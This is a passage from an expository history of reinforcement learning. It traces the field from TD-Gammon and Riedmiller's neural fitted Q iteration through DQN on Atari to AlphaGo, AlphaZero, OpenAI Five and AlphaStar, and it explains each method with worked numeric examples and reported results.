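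They also found that even small differences between training and deployment conditions can make a policy perform much worse, and concluded that robots need to keep learning on the device itself. Sticky actions test whether an agent can cope with one small, known disturbance, whereas a physical joystick adds disturbances that nobody specified in advance. This is closer to the tasks free of experimenters' influence that Bellemare and colleagues asked for.

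## From neural controllers to deep Q-networks

The agents in the 2013 Atari study by Bellemare and colleagues relied on hand-designed features. A neural network can learn its own, as one did for backgammon in 1992, but for the next twenty years researchers struggled to get similar results in other tasks.

### TD-Gammon

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, described a network that learned backgammon by playing both sides of the board. This work grew into the program TD-Gammon. The network received only the bare position, encoded as 198 numbers. For each of the board's 24 points, four numbers encoded how many white pieces stood there and four encoded how many black pieces did. The remaining six covered captured pieces, pieces already off the board and whose turn it was. In the simplest version, the network had one output, an estimate of White's chance of winning.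 To choose a move, the program had the network rate the position after each legal move, then picked the move with the highest rating when playing White and the lowest when playing Black.

The program learned from the difference between successive predictions, a method called temporal difference learning. Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance in one position and 0.60 in the next. The later estimate is usually better, so the program adjusts the weights to raise the earlier one. Positions from further back in the game get a smaller share of the correction, with 70% for the one before, 49% for the one before that, and so on. After the last move, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if not) replaces the next prediction. Q-learning works on the same principle but rates actions. In backgammon the program can use the rules to work out what each move leads to, so rating positions is enough.

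After training, the network played at a fairly strong intermediate level. It was clearly better than ordinary commercial programs, and also better than similar networks trained on a large collection of expert moves. When Tesauro added hand-crafted features to the input, the networks came close to expert level and did well against world-class players. So the network found useful features on its own, but the hand-crafted ones still helped a good deal.

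Tesauro also tested the networks on a simple endgame for which a computer can calculate the exact odds. Their estimates were typically off by about 10%, although telling a good move from a slightly worse one often requires accuracy of 1% or better. The networks still chose well, because a player only has to rank the moves correctly. In Tesauro's example, the true chances after two moves are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move even though its estimates are far off.

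### Why other games did not follow

Tesauro had no theoretical guarantee that this would work. Mathematicians had proved that temporal difference learning converges for linear networks, which have no hidden layers, but not for networks like his. He also worried that a program learning from its own games might settle into a consistent but poor style of play.

Researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers had less success. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recall that many people concluded that backgammon was a special case. The dice bring up new positions even if the program always makes the move it rates highest, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Another group got a reasonable backgammon player from a much simpler method, which made random changes to a network and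 kept those that won more games. This supports the idea that much of the success was due to the game itself. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the soccer simulator is full of random noise and neural networks did not do especially well there either.

Other researchers then showed that estimates could grow without limit when Q-learning used a neural network. Most of the field turned to weighted sums of features, which had better guarantees. Stone's keepaway experiments, which used tile coding, date from this period.

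### How a network forgets

In *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, Riedmiller (2005) blamed much of the trouble on the way a neural network stores what it has learned. Changing the weights for one situation can alter the estimates for any other, whereas a table keeps each value in its own entry, and in tile coding distant situations share no tiles.

A formula with two adjustable numbers is enough to show the effect. The learner estimates the value of a situation as w × x + b, where x is a feature of the situation, and adjusts w and b with a step size of 0.1. Situation A has x = 1 and a correct value of 1. Situation B has x = 2 and a correct value of 4.

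| | w | b | Estimate for A (correct: 1) | Estimate for B (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After one update for B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| After many updates for B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| After many updates for A and B in turn | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

Learning about B ruins the estimate for A, although nothing about A has changed. The formula can fit both, but only if the learner keeps practicing A while learning B.

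An agent that learns from each experience as it happens rarely practices evenly. A robot that spends five minutes in one corner of a field gets thousands of nearly identical experiences in a row, and its network adapts to that corner at the expense of the rest. Riedmiller reported that learning this way typically took several tens of thousands of episodes, far too many for a real machine. The network forgets because correcting its estimate for one situation also changes its estimates for others. This also makes networks attractive, since a correction can improve the estimates for similar situations. Riedmiller wanted to keep this benefit without the forgetting.

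### Neural fitted Q iteration

Riedmiller's solution was to keep every experience and retrain the network on all of them:

1. The program stores each transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state. It doesn't have to store the cost of the step, because the designer defines the costs and can change them later without collecting new data.
2. For every stored transition, it computes a target by adding the cost of the step to the lowest Q-value the current network gives for the next state. (The method counts costs instead of rewards, so low values are good.) If the next state is a failure, such as a fallen pole, the target is 1.
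3. It trains the network on the whole set until the network reproduces the targets.
4. It uses the new network to compute new targets and returns to step 3.

Because the targets stay fixed while the network trains, step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network on labeled pictures. Riedmiller could therefore use an existing supervised learning method that was fast and reliable.

Each round carries information one step further from the goal. Suppose every step costs 0.01 and the first network outputs 0 everywhere. In the first round, every ordinary transition gets a target of 0.01. In the second, states two or more steps from the goal get 0.02, and in the third, states three or more steps away get 0.03. After enough rounds, the Q-values reflect how many steps it takes to reach the goal.

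Tasks with no end, such as keeping a pole upright indefinitely, caused a new problem. In the lecture slides *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, Riedmiller explains that all the Q-values in these tasks tend to rise toward 1 because nothing keeps them low. One remedy is to add invented training examples from the middle of the goal region with a target of 0.

Riedmiller tested the method on three simulated tasks with the same small network, which had two hidden layers of five units each.

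| Task | Practice needed for a successful policy | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole for 300 seconds | 200 episodes, about 2 minutes, for success in all 50 runs | Q-learning with stored experience and a weighted sum of features needed about 750 episodes |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car) | 71 episodes, 2 minutes 19 seconds, on average | Best policies took 28.7 steps, compared with 29.0 for a table trained for 300,000 episodes |
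| Move a cart to the middle of its track and keep its pole upright | 197 episodes, 4 minutes 49 seconds, on average | Best policies spent 133 steps outside the target zone, compared with 402 for a hand-designed controller |

The method needs far less training than earlier ones. According to the slides, an earlier neural method needed over 100,000 episodes for the third task, and a table needed over two million. The claims about quality are weaker because Riedmiller picked the best policy that appeared at any point in 500 episodes. The hand-designed controller also had to be stable and stay within the motor's limits, and nobody had optimized it for speed.

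The method also worked on real machines. In 2006 a car at Stanford learned to follow a track smoothly in under 20 minutes of driving, with an ordinary controller ready to take over. The Brainstormers' dribbling robot practiced for only two sessions of about 15 minutes each, but after each session a computer spent about three hours retraining the network.

### From prepared inputs to camera images

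In all of these tasks, people had chosen the network's inputs, such as the angle of the pole. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, tried to avoid this step by adding an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input and so needs no labeled pictures. A middle layer has very few units, so the whole picture has to pass through a few numbers. If the network can still reproduce the picture well, those numbers contain most of what was in it and can serve as features.

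Their first test was a simulated agent in a small room with walls. The program's only view of the room was a noisy picture of 30 by 30 pixels, which the auto-encoder reduced to two numbers. The program cycled through exploring, retraining the auto-encoder on all its pictures, and computing Q-values from the two numbers. Each time the auto-encoder changed, the old Q-values became useless, but the program could compute new ones at once from the stored transitions, without moving the agent again.

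Within 500 episodes, the agent's routes to the goal averaged less than half a step longer than the shortest possible. Lange and Riedmiller then showed the room on a monitor and filmed the screen with a video camera, which added uneven lighting and distortion, and the result was almost as good. To their knowledge, no one had previously applied reinforcement learning to real camera images without hand-written image processing.

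They also found that sharing filter weights across the picture, a technique from image recognition, helped greatly when there were few pictures to train on. With 155 training pictures, a classifier that used the two numbers to identify which of 36 tiles the agent was in had an error rate of 75% without shared weights and 36% with them.

A single picture doesn't show how fast something is moving, so Lange and Riedmiller suggested also using the features of the previous picture. They reported promising first results with a slot car, a toy car that flies off the track if it takes a bend too fast. Riedmiller's group had already used neural fitted Q iteration to drive such a car in 2008, but that program received the car's position as an input. *Autonomous reinforcement learning on raw visual input data* (Lange, Riedmiller and Voigtlander, 2012) presented a version that worked from a camera as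 a proof of concept. This system had to learn both how to drive and which information to extract from the images.

The weakness of this design is that the auto-encoder is trained to copy images without regard to the task. In a game like Pong, the ball is only a few pixels wide, so an auto-encoder that leaves it out still makes an almost perfect copy, even though the agent needs the ball's position to play.

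### How the deep Q-network works

Mnih, Riedmiller and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the separate auto-encoder. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes the picture as input and outputs Q-values, and the errors in the Q-values train every layer. The network learns to detect the ball because the ball affects the score. The first paper appeared in 2013, and *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) gave a fuller account in *Nature* in 2015.

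Some Atari objects flicker because the console draws them only in every other frame, so the program combines each frame with the one before by keeping the brighter value of each pixel. It then discards the color and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four pictures together, so its input shows which way things are moving. The program chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, making 15 decisions per second of play.

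Three convolutional layers process these pictures. Each consists of small filters that slide across the image and respond wherever a certain pattern appears, so a filter that detects a ball in one corner detects it everywhere. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and about 8,000 weights. It would have about 360 million if every output had its own weight for every input. A layer of 512 units follows the convolutional layers, and the whole network has about 1.7 million weights.

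DQN's last layer has one output for each joystick action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single run of the network gives all the Q-values. Earlier networks, including Riedmiller's, took the action as an input, so the program had to run the network once for each action it considered.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, the average over stored experiences of:

[r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′, from the target network) − Q(s, a)]²

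This is the squared error from Q-learning, except for the target network. The discount γ is 0.99. In the earlier Q-learning example, with an estimate of 2, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 5, the target is now 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 and the error is 5.95 − 2 = 3.95.

The program draws the experiences at random from a memory of the most recent million, which cover about 18 hours of play. Lin introduced this technique, called experience replay, in 1992. It prevents the kind of forgetting that Riedmiller described, because old situations keep coming up during training, and it lets the agent learn from the same experience several times. It also breaks a feedback loop. An agent that currently prefers to move left sees mostly the left side of the screen, so without replay it would train mostly on that side.

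Replay also requires an off-policy learning method such as Q-learning, because the actions in the memory came from older versions of the policy. Sarsa, which the earlier Atari agents used, is on-policy and does not suit old data.

Neural fitted Q iteration also trained on old experiences, but it used all of them in every round, which would have been far too slow with a network and dataset as large as the 2013 system's. That system made 50,000 updates of 32 experiences each in about half an hour. At that speed, one pass through a million experiences would take about 19 minutes, and Riedmiller's method makes many passes in each of hundreds of rounds.

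The target network deals with a different kind of instability. Successive frames look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for one usually raises the estimate for the next, and the target depends on that next estimate. If each update raises both estimates by 0.1, the target rises by 0.099, and the gap of 3.95 in the example shrinks by only 0.001. Mnih and colleagues therefore computed the targets with a separate copy of the network, which they refreshed only every 10,000 updates. Between refreshes the target stays still, so the estimate can catch up. The 2013 version did not have this copy.

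They also limited the error in each update to the range from −1 to 1, and during training counted every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same step size in all games, whether a hit was worth 1 point or 200, but it also kept the agent from telling a large reward from a small one.

### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 paper covered seven games. The table shows average scores. The best earlier method is either the Sarsa agent of Bellemare and colleagues or an improved version that also learned which parts of the screen the player controls.

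| Game | Random play | Best earlier method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN scored at least twice as much as the earlier agents in every game except Pong, where they lost nearly every point and it won nearly every point. It beat the human expert in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues described its Beam Rider score as close to human performance, though it was about half the expert's. In Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, it scored far below the expert.

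Peter Stone, who had worked on the keepaway experiments, had also turned to Atari games by then. He and two colleagues evolved a network for each game. The method's best single game of Space Invaders reached 1,720 points, compared with 1,075 for DQN's best, but it used a hand-written program to locate the objects on the screen. Mnih and colleagues argued that the method relied heavily on finding one fixed sequence of moves that worked, the same weakness that Machado and colleagues later exposed with the Brute.

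For the 2015 paper, DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games, using a larger network and the target network. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods in 43 of them. Its human-normalized score, measured against a professional games tester, was above 0.75 in 29 games. Its successes included shooters, boxing and a car race. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and destroy many bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it did no better than random play.

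These results are strong evidence of general competence in one respect, because the method worked on new games without redesign. Mnih and colleagues chose their settings by informal trials on five games and kept them fixed for the other 44. However, they trained a new network from scratch for each game, and no single network could play two of them.

The comparison with people is less fair. The tester had about two hours of practice per game, while DQN had about 38 days, more than 450 times as much. The paper's title refers to human-level control, but a person can learn to play Pong well in far less than 38 days. DQN also received the number of lives left, and during training it used this to treat each lost life as the end of a game.

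### Removing replay and the target network

Mnih and colleagues also ran an ablation, training versions of DQN with parts removed. They trained each version on five games for 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three step sizes, and reported the highest average score. They also tested a version that kept replay and the target network but replaced the deep network with a weighted sum. The scores below are rounded.

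| Game | Full DQN | No target network | No replay | Neither | Weighted sum with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,010 | 831 | 142 | 29 | 62 |
| River Raid | 7,450 | 4,100 | 2,870 | 1,450 | 2,350 |
| Seaquest | 2,890 | 823 | 1,000 | 276 | 657 |
| Space Invaders | 1,090 | 826 | 373 | 302 | 301 |

Without replay, the agent lost between 61% and 97% of its score. Without the target network, it lost between 17% and 72%, and Seaquest was the only game where this loss was larger than the loss without replay. A deep network with neither did no better than a weighted sum with both, so network size alone does not explain the results. The weighted sum also scored far below the full system in every game, so replay and the target network were not enough by themselves.

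These comparisons have some limits. Mnih and colleagues chose the other settings for the complete system, which puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage, and three of the five games were among those they used to choose the settings. They also reported each version's highest average score during training, which favors unstable versions whose scores may have fallen later. But most of the gaps are far too large for these problems to explain.

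### Where the parts came from

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues called neural fitted Q iteration, which came from the robot-control work, perhaps the most similar earlier work to DQN. Both methods train a neural network on stored experience and hold the targets fixed while the network learns. Lange and Riedmiller had also connected camera images to actions, using filters that share weights, three years before DQN.

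It is harder to show that DQN took replay and fixed targets from Riedmiller's work. Both DeepMind papers credit replay to Lin, whose experiments combined Q-learning with a simple neural network, and Riedmiller's 2005 paper describes its own method as a special form of Lin's technique. Fixed targets also predate Riedmiller's method, which built on fitted value iteration, analyzed by Geoffrey Gordon in 1995, and on a version by Damien Ernst and colleagues that used decision trees. The target network could have come through Riedmiller, but anyone who knew this literature could have thought of it. The *Nature* paper's list of contributions names Riedmiller among ten people who worked out the problem and the technical framework, but not among the four who developed and tested the algorithms.

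DQN also lost the main advantage of the robot method. Riedmiller wanted a controller to learn from a few minutes of experience, because real machines are slow and fragile. DQN needed 38 days of play for each game, or about five years for all 49. It still reused old experience, but mainly to make learning stable.

The Atari platform mattered most because an emulator could supply five years of practice, which no robot could have done, and many copies could run at the same time. The platform also came with a reward in every game and published scores to beat. DeepMind ran its experiments on 49 games because earlier results existed for them. Without the platform, researchers could have built a similar set of tasks, but that would have taken time, and the tasks would not have been independent of the experimenters. Two of the platform's four creators, Bellemare and Joel Veness, also co-wrote the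 *Nature* paper.

The network itself came from image recognition. Convolutional networks had been used to read handwritten characters since the 1990s, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a large one to win an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained it on graphics processors, chips made for drawing video-game graphics that can also do the arithmetic of neural networks very quickly. The 2013 DQN used their code, which accepted only square images, so Mnih and colleagues had to crop the Atari screen to 84 by 84 pixels.

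"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) cites the success of deep learning in vision and speech as its motivation and takes Tesauro's TD-Gammon as its starting point. It explores what two decades of faster hardware and better networks could add to Tesauro's approach. This account does not mention robot soccer, though that does not rule out an influence.

### Whether the robot-soccer work was necessary

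For robot soccer to have been necessary for DQN, three things would all have to be true.

First, DQN would have to depend on something that only neural fitted Q iteration could supply. In the ablation, replacing the deep network reduced performance the most, and removing replay usually reduced it the second most. But convolutional networks were already available from image recognition, and replay was available from Lin. Fixed targets are the best candidate, but they also had other sources, and the 2013 version of DQN beat all earlier learning agents without a separate target network.

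Second, neural fitted Q iteration would have to depend on soccer. Riedmiller's slides date a neural controller for the cart and pole to 1996, and work on motor control for German car companies to 1996–1998, before the group took up RoboCup. The 2005 paper tested the method only on standard control problems and did not mention soccer. The Brainstormers gave the method a demanding use and showed that it worked outside the laboratory, but industrial control already required learning from little data.

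The third condition is that nobody else would have combined deep networks with Q-learning at about the same time. This is the hardest condition to judge because it concerns something that did not happen. Other groups had already used neural networks to estimate values or policies, and after the 2012 result in image recognition, trying the same kind of network on games was an obvious next step. Someone would probably have done it within a few years.

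The first two conditions are probably false and the third is doubtful, but a weaker claim is easier to defend. By 2013 most of the field distrusted neural networks for reinforcement learning, but Riedmiller's group had spent years getting them to work on real cars and robots. A team that included someone with this experience had more reason to expect that neural networks could be made stable in reinforcement learning, and knew some of the ways they fail. That may have led to DQN sooner or saved DeepMind some dead ends, but no ablation can measure the effect.

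## Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft: learning by self-play

The opponents in an Atari game never improve, so an agent that can beat them has little more to learn from them. In Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, people play against each other, and a program needs strong practice opponents to beat the best players. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI got such opponents through self-play, training agents against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Tesauro's backgammon program had learned the same way.

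### An opponent of matching strength

A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results never show which moves were better. Playing only very weak opponents causes the same problem, because the beginner soon wins every game. In self-play, the agent plays an equally strong copy of itself, so it wins about half its games, and a slightly better move leads to slightly more wins. The copy improves as the agent does.

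But an agent can beat its latest copy without getting better overall. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, training against the new copy teaches it scissors, and the next round teaches it rock again. Each version beats the one before it, yet the fourth is the same as the first.

One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to train the agent against all its earlier versions. If those are one rock player and one paper player, paper wins half its games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half, so the agent stays with paper. Once enough paper players accumulate, scissors becomes the best reply, and in the long run the three moves approach equal shares. No opponent can gain an advantage over that mixture, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that fictitious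 self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on its StarCraft program AlphaStar.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²⁴ in chess.

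Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo makes this search manageable with two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to follow every line to the end. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

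1. The policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly, while the best earlier program managed 44%.
2. A copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, earning 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ended up beating the original network in over 80% of games.
3. The improved network played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. In an earlier attempt with every position from complete human games, it had memorized the results.

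To choose a move, AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had helped CadiaPlayer win the General Game Playing contest. It runs many simulations, each of which follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. The first is the move's average result so far, between −1 and 1. The second is a bonus:

bonus = c × probability × √(simulations so far) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c controls how widely the search explores. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The table shows an invented position after 100 simulations, with c = 1.

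| Move | Probability | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.166 |
| B | 0.20 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.091 | 0.111 |

The other moves have probabilities below 1% and no visits, so their totals are below 0.1. The next simulation starts with B. AlphaGo picks the opponent's reply by the same rule, then its own next move, and so on until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. It evaluates this position with the value network and by having a much faster, cruder policy play the game to the end. If the value network rates the position as even, or 0, and the policy loses, for −1, AlphaGo averages the two and gets −0.5.

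This result counts toward the average of every move on the path. B's average drops to (30 × 0.12 − 0.5) ÷ 31 = 0.10 and its total to 0.163, so the next simulation starts with A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. An average over many visits is also less likely to be a fluke.

This search takes its probabilities from the network that imitates people, although the self-play version is the stronger player by itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that the imitating network works better in the search because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trains the network to find a single best one.

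AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, with five seconds per move. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. It used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in that match. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random moves and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it uses search during training as well as during matches. If its network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search looks ahead and spends 60% of its simulations on that move, training raises the network's probability toward 60%. Training also shifts the network's estimate of the winner toward the actual result of the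 game. The better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's specialized chips for neural networks (TPUs) while the older version used 48. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. A larger version played 29 million games against itself over 40 days.

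AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report 100-game matches with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
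| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, criticized the chess match for its fixed minute per move and for DeepMind's Stockfish settings, which allowed only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, with more usual time limits, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method can also be strong. Its generality is still narrow, because chess, shogi and Go are all two-player board games in which both players can see the whole position, and the program receives the rules in advance.

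### Search inside a learning program

AlphaGo depends heavily on search, though it is sometimes taken as proof that learning replaced symbolic AI. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of search by having AlphaGo Zero's network play the move it rated most probable, without looking ahead. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144), while the full program had 5,185. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games. Nobody can check that forecast, but the full program was clearly much stronger.

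In Newell and Simon's terms, the board position is the state, the legal moves are the operators, and the networks supply the heuristic. People still wrote down exactly what each operator does, as they had for A* and STRIPS. But AlphaZero learned its heuristic, whereas Stockfish scored positions with a formula whose features people had designed. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

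*AlphaGo is born* (2016), a post on a Princeton blog, described AlphaGo as Monte Carlo tree search, then the state of the art, combined with new deep learning techniques. But AlphaGo is only partly symbolic, because its knowledge of good play is stored in the weights of its networks and nobody can read it as rules.

Search works well in Go because the rules are simple and exact, and both players see the whole board. Dota 2 and StarCraft are harder to search because they run in real time and hide much of the map. The programs that played them chose their actions without searching ahead.

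### OpenAI Five and very large amounts of play

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight across a map, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. It received around 16,000 numbers at each step and had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

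In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) attribute their Dota 2 program's success mainly to scale. They used an existing learning method that adjusts the policy directly. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Rewards for winning alone would have been rare, so it also received rewards for things like collecting resources, minus the rewards the other team earned.

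OpenAI Five learned from batches of about 2 million steps, with one batch roughly every two seconds. Each step covers 0.133 seconds of the game, so it learned from about a year of play every four minutes. Training ran for 180 days over ten months. Even at half that rate, the total would be over 30,000 years of play, compared with 38 days per game for the deep Q-network (DQN).

The team had so much new experience available that it didn't need to reuse data. In small tests, using each piece of data two or three times made learning about twice as slow, so the team aimed to use everything only once. Riedmiller's robots had minutes of experience rather than millennia, so they had to reuse it.

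On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether unusual tactics could beat it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) and lost to 29 of the 3,193 teams it played. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

Several restrictions made the game easier for the program:

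- It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, in matches limited to those heroes.
- Neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules bought its items and controlled its courier.
- It received the state of the game as data, all at once, while a person has to look around the map on a screen.

OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human figure of about 250. Berner and colleagues don't believe it gained a significant advantage from receiving game information differently from human players, but they did not test this.

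The game also changed while the program was training. Starting again after each update would have taken too long, so the team developed ways to transfer the old network's skill to a new one, and did this over twenty times. Afterward they trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game and the system. It needed two months and about a fifth of the original computing, and beat the first agent in over 98% of games. Much of the original computing was therefore needed because the team was developing the system while training it.

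### StarCraft, from contest bots to AlphaStar

In StarCraft, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. Since 2010, researchers have held contests for programs that play the original game. Overmind won the first major tournament. It came from a group at UC Berkeley led by Dan Klein, co-author of the Pac-Man projects. Overmind steered its flying units by letting targets attract them and enemy defenses push them away, much as sonar echoes pushed Brooks's robot Allen. Oriol Vinyals, a strong player and then a Berkeley student, was on the team and later led AlphaStar's development.

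The table compares the contest programs with AlphaStar, which played the sequel, StarCraft II. Both columns come from Vinyals and colleagues, who had an interest in showing how far AlphaStar had advanced.

| | Contest programs | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Mostly hand-written rules, combined with search, simulation or building plans taken from past games | One neural network for strategy and for control of units |
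| Speed | Some of the best made tens of thousands of actions a minute | At most 22 actions in five seconds |
| View | Some saw the whole map at once | A movable camera, like a person's |
| Results against people | No wins against professionals or even strong amateurs | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

StarCraft programs already used machine learning before 2019, and search was more common in the earlier ones. The main change was that one network learned the whole game. Previously, people had written the strategy and used learning or search only for parts of the game.

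AlphaStar still relied heavily on human play. Its network first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for moving too far from human play and extra rewards for following strategies from human games. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the version trained with it. An agent exploring at random is very unlikely to build an air force and learn to use it, because its first clumsy attempts lose to the ground army it already knows how to control.

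### A league to prevent circling

StarCraft has many strategies that beat each other in circles. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, a growing collection of agents and saved copies that play one another. It had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** have to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against saved players from the league.
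- **Main exploiters** play mainly against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that no one in the league can beat.

Fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the agent always defeats. AlphaStar mostly chose past opponents in proportion to how hard they were to beat. In the simplest version of the rule, an opponent's weight is the agent's chance of losing to it. If the agent beats three old versions in 100%, 90% and 50% of games, their weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent never plays the first, and plays the second 17% of the time and the third 83%. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that had moved on to paper would keep meeting the scissors players that beat it.

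Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in smaller experiments on one map. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against past opponents. But the agent trained by plain self-play forgot more. Its win rate against its most difficult past opponent averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

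The finished league still contained many circles, trios in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A. About 3 million of them included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but that can explain only part of the difference, so the main agents had mostly improved without circling.

Training took 44 days, with 12 agents learning at once, each using 32 TPUs and 16,000 parallel games. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official online server and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with each of the three races, at ratings between 5,835 and 6,275. Dario Wünsch, a professional player, was rated about 6,336, so AlphaStar was very strong but not clearly better than the best human players.

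Wünsch judged the match conditions fair, but he was not independent, as he was one of the paper's authors. An earlier version without the camera limit had won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. A version with a prototype camera then lost to Komincz. The anonymous games also did not show whether people could beat the final version if they practiced against it.

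### What the computing bought

These results required computing power that few universities could afford. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games and 64 newer ones to train its networks. OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days, the amount of computation a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do in 770 days.

Later work reduced the computing power needed to learn Go. David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, surpassed two earlier copies of DeepMind's approach after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. Part of the saving came from knowledge of Go. For example, KataGo receives a map of the stones that can be captured in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders without such help and did so only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. Game-specific knowledge still sped up progress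 but made programs less general, as it had for the soccer programs.

### A weak player that beats strong Go programs

The more serious criticism concerns what self-play leaves out. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.

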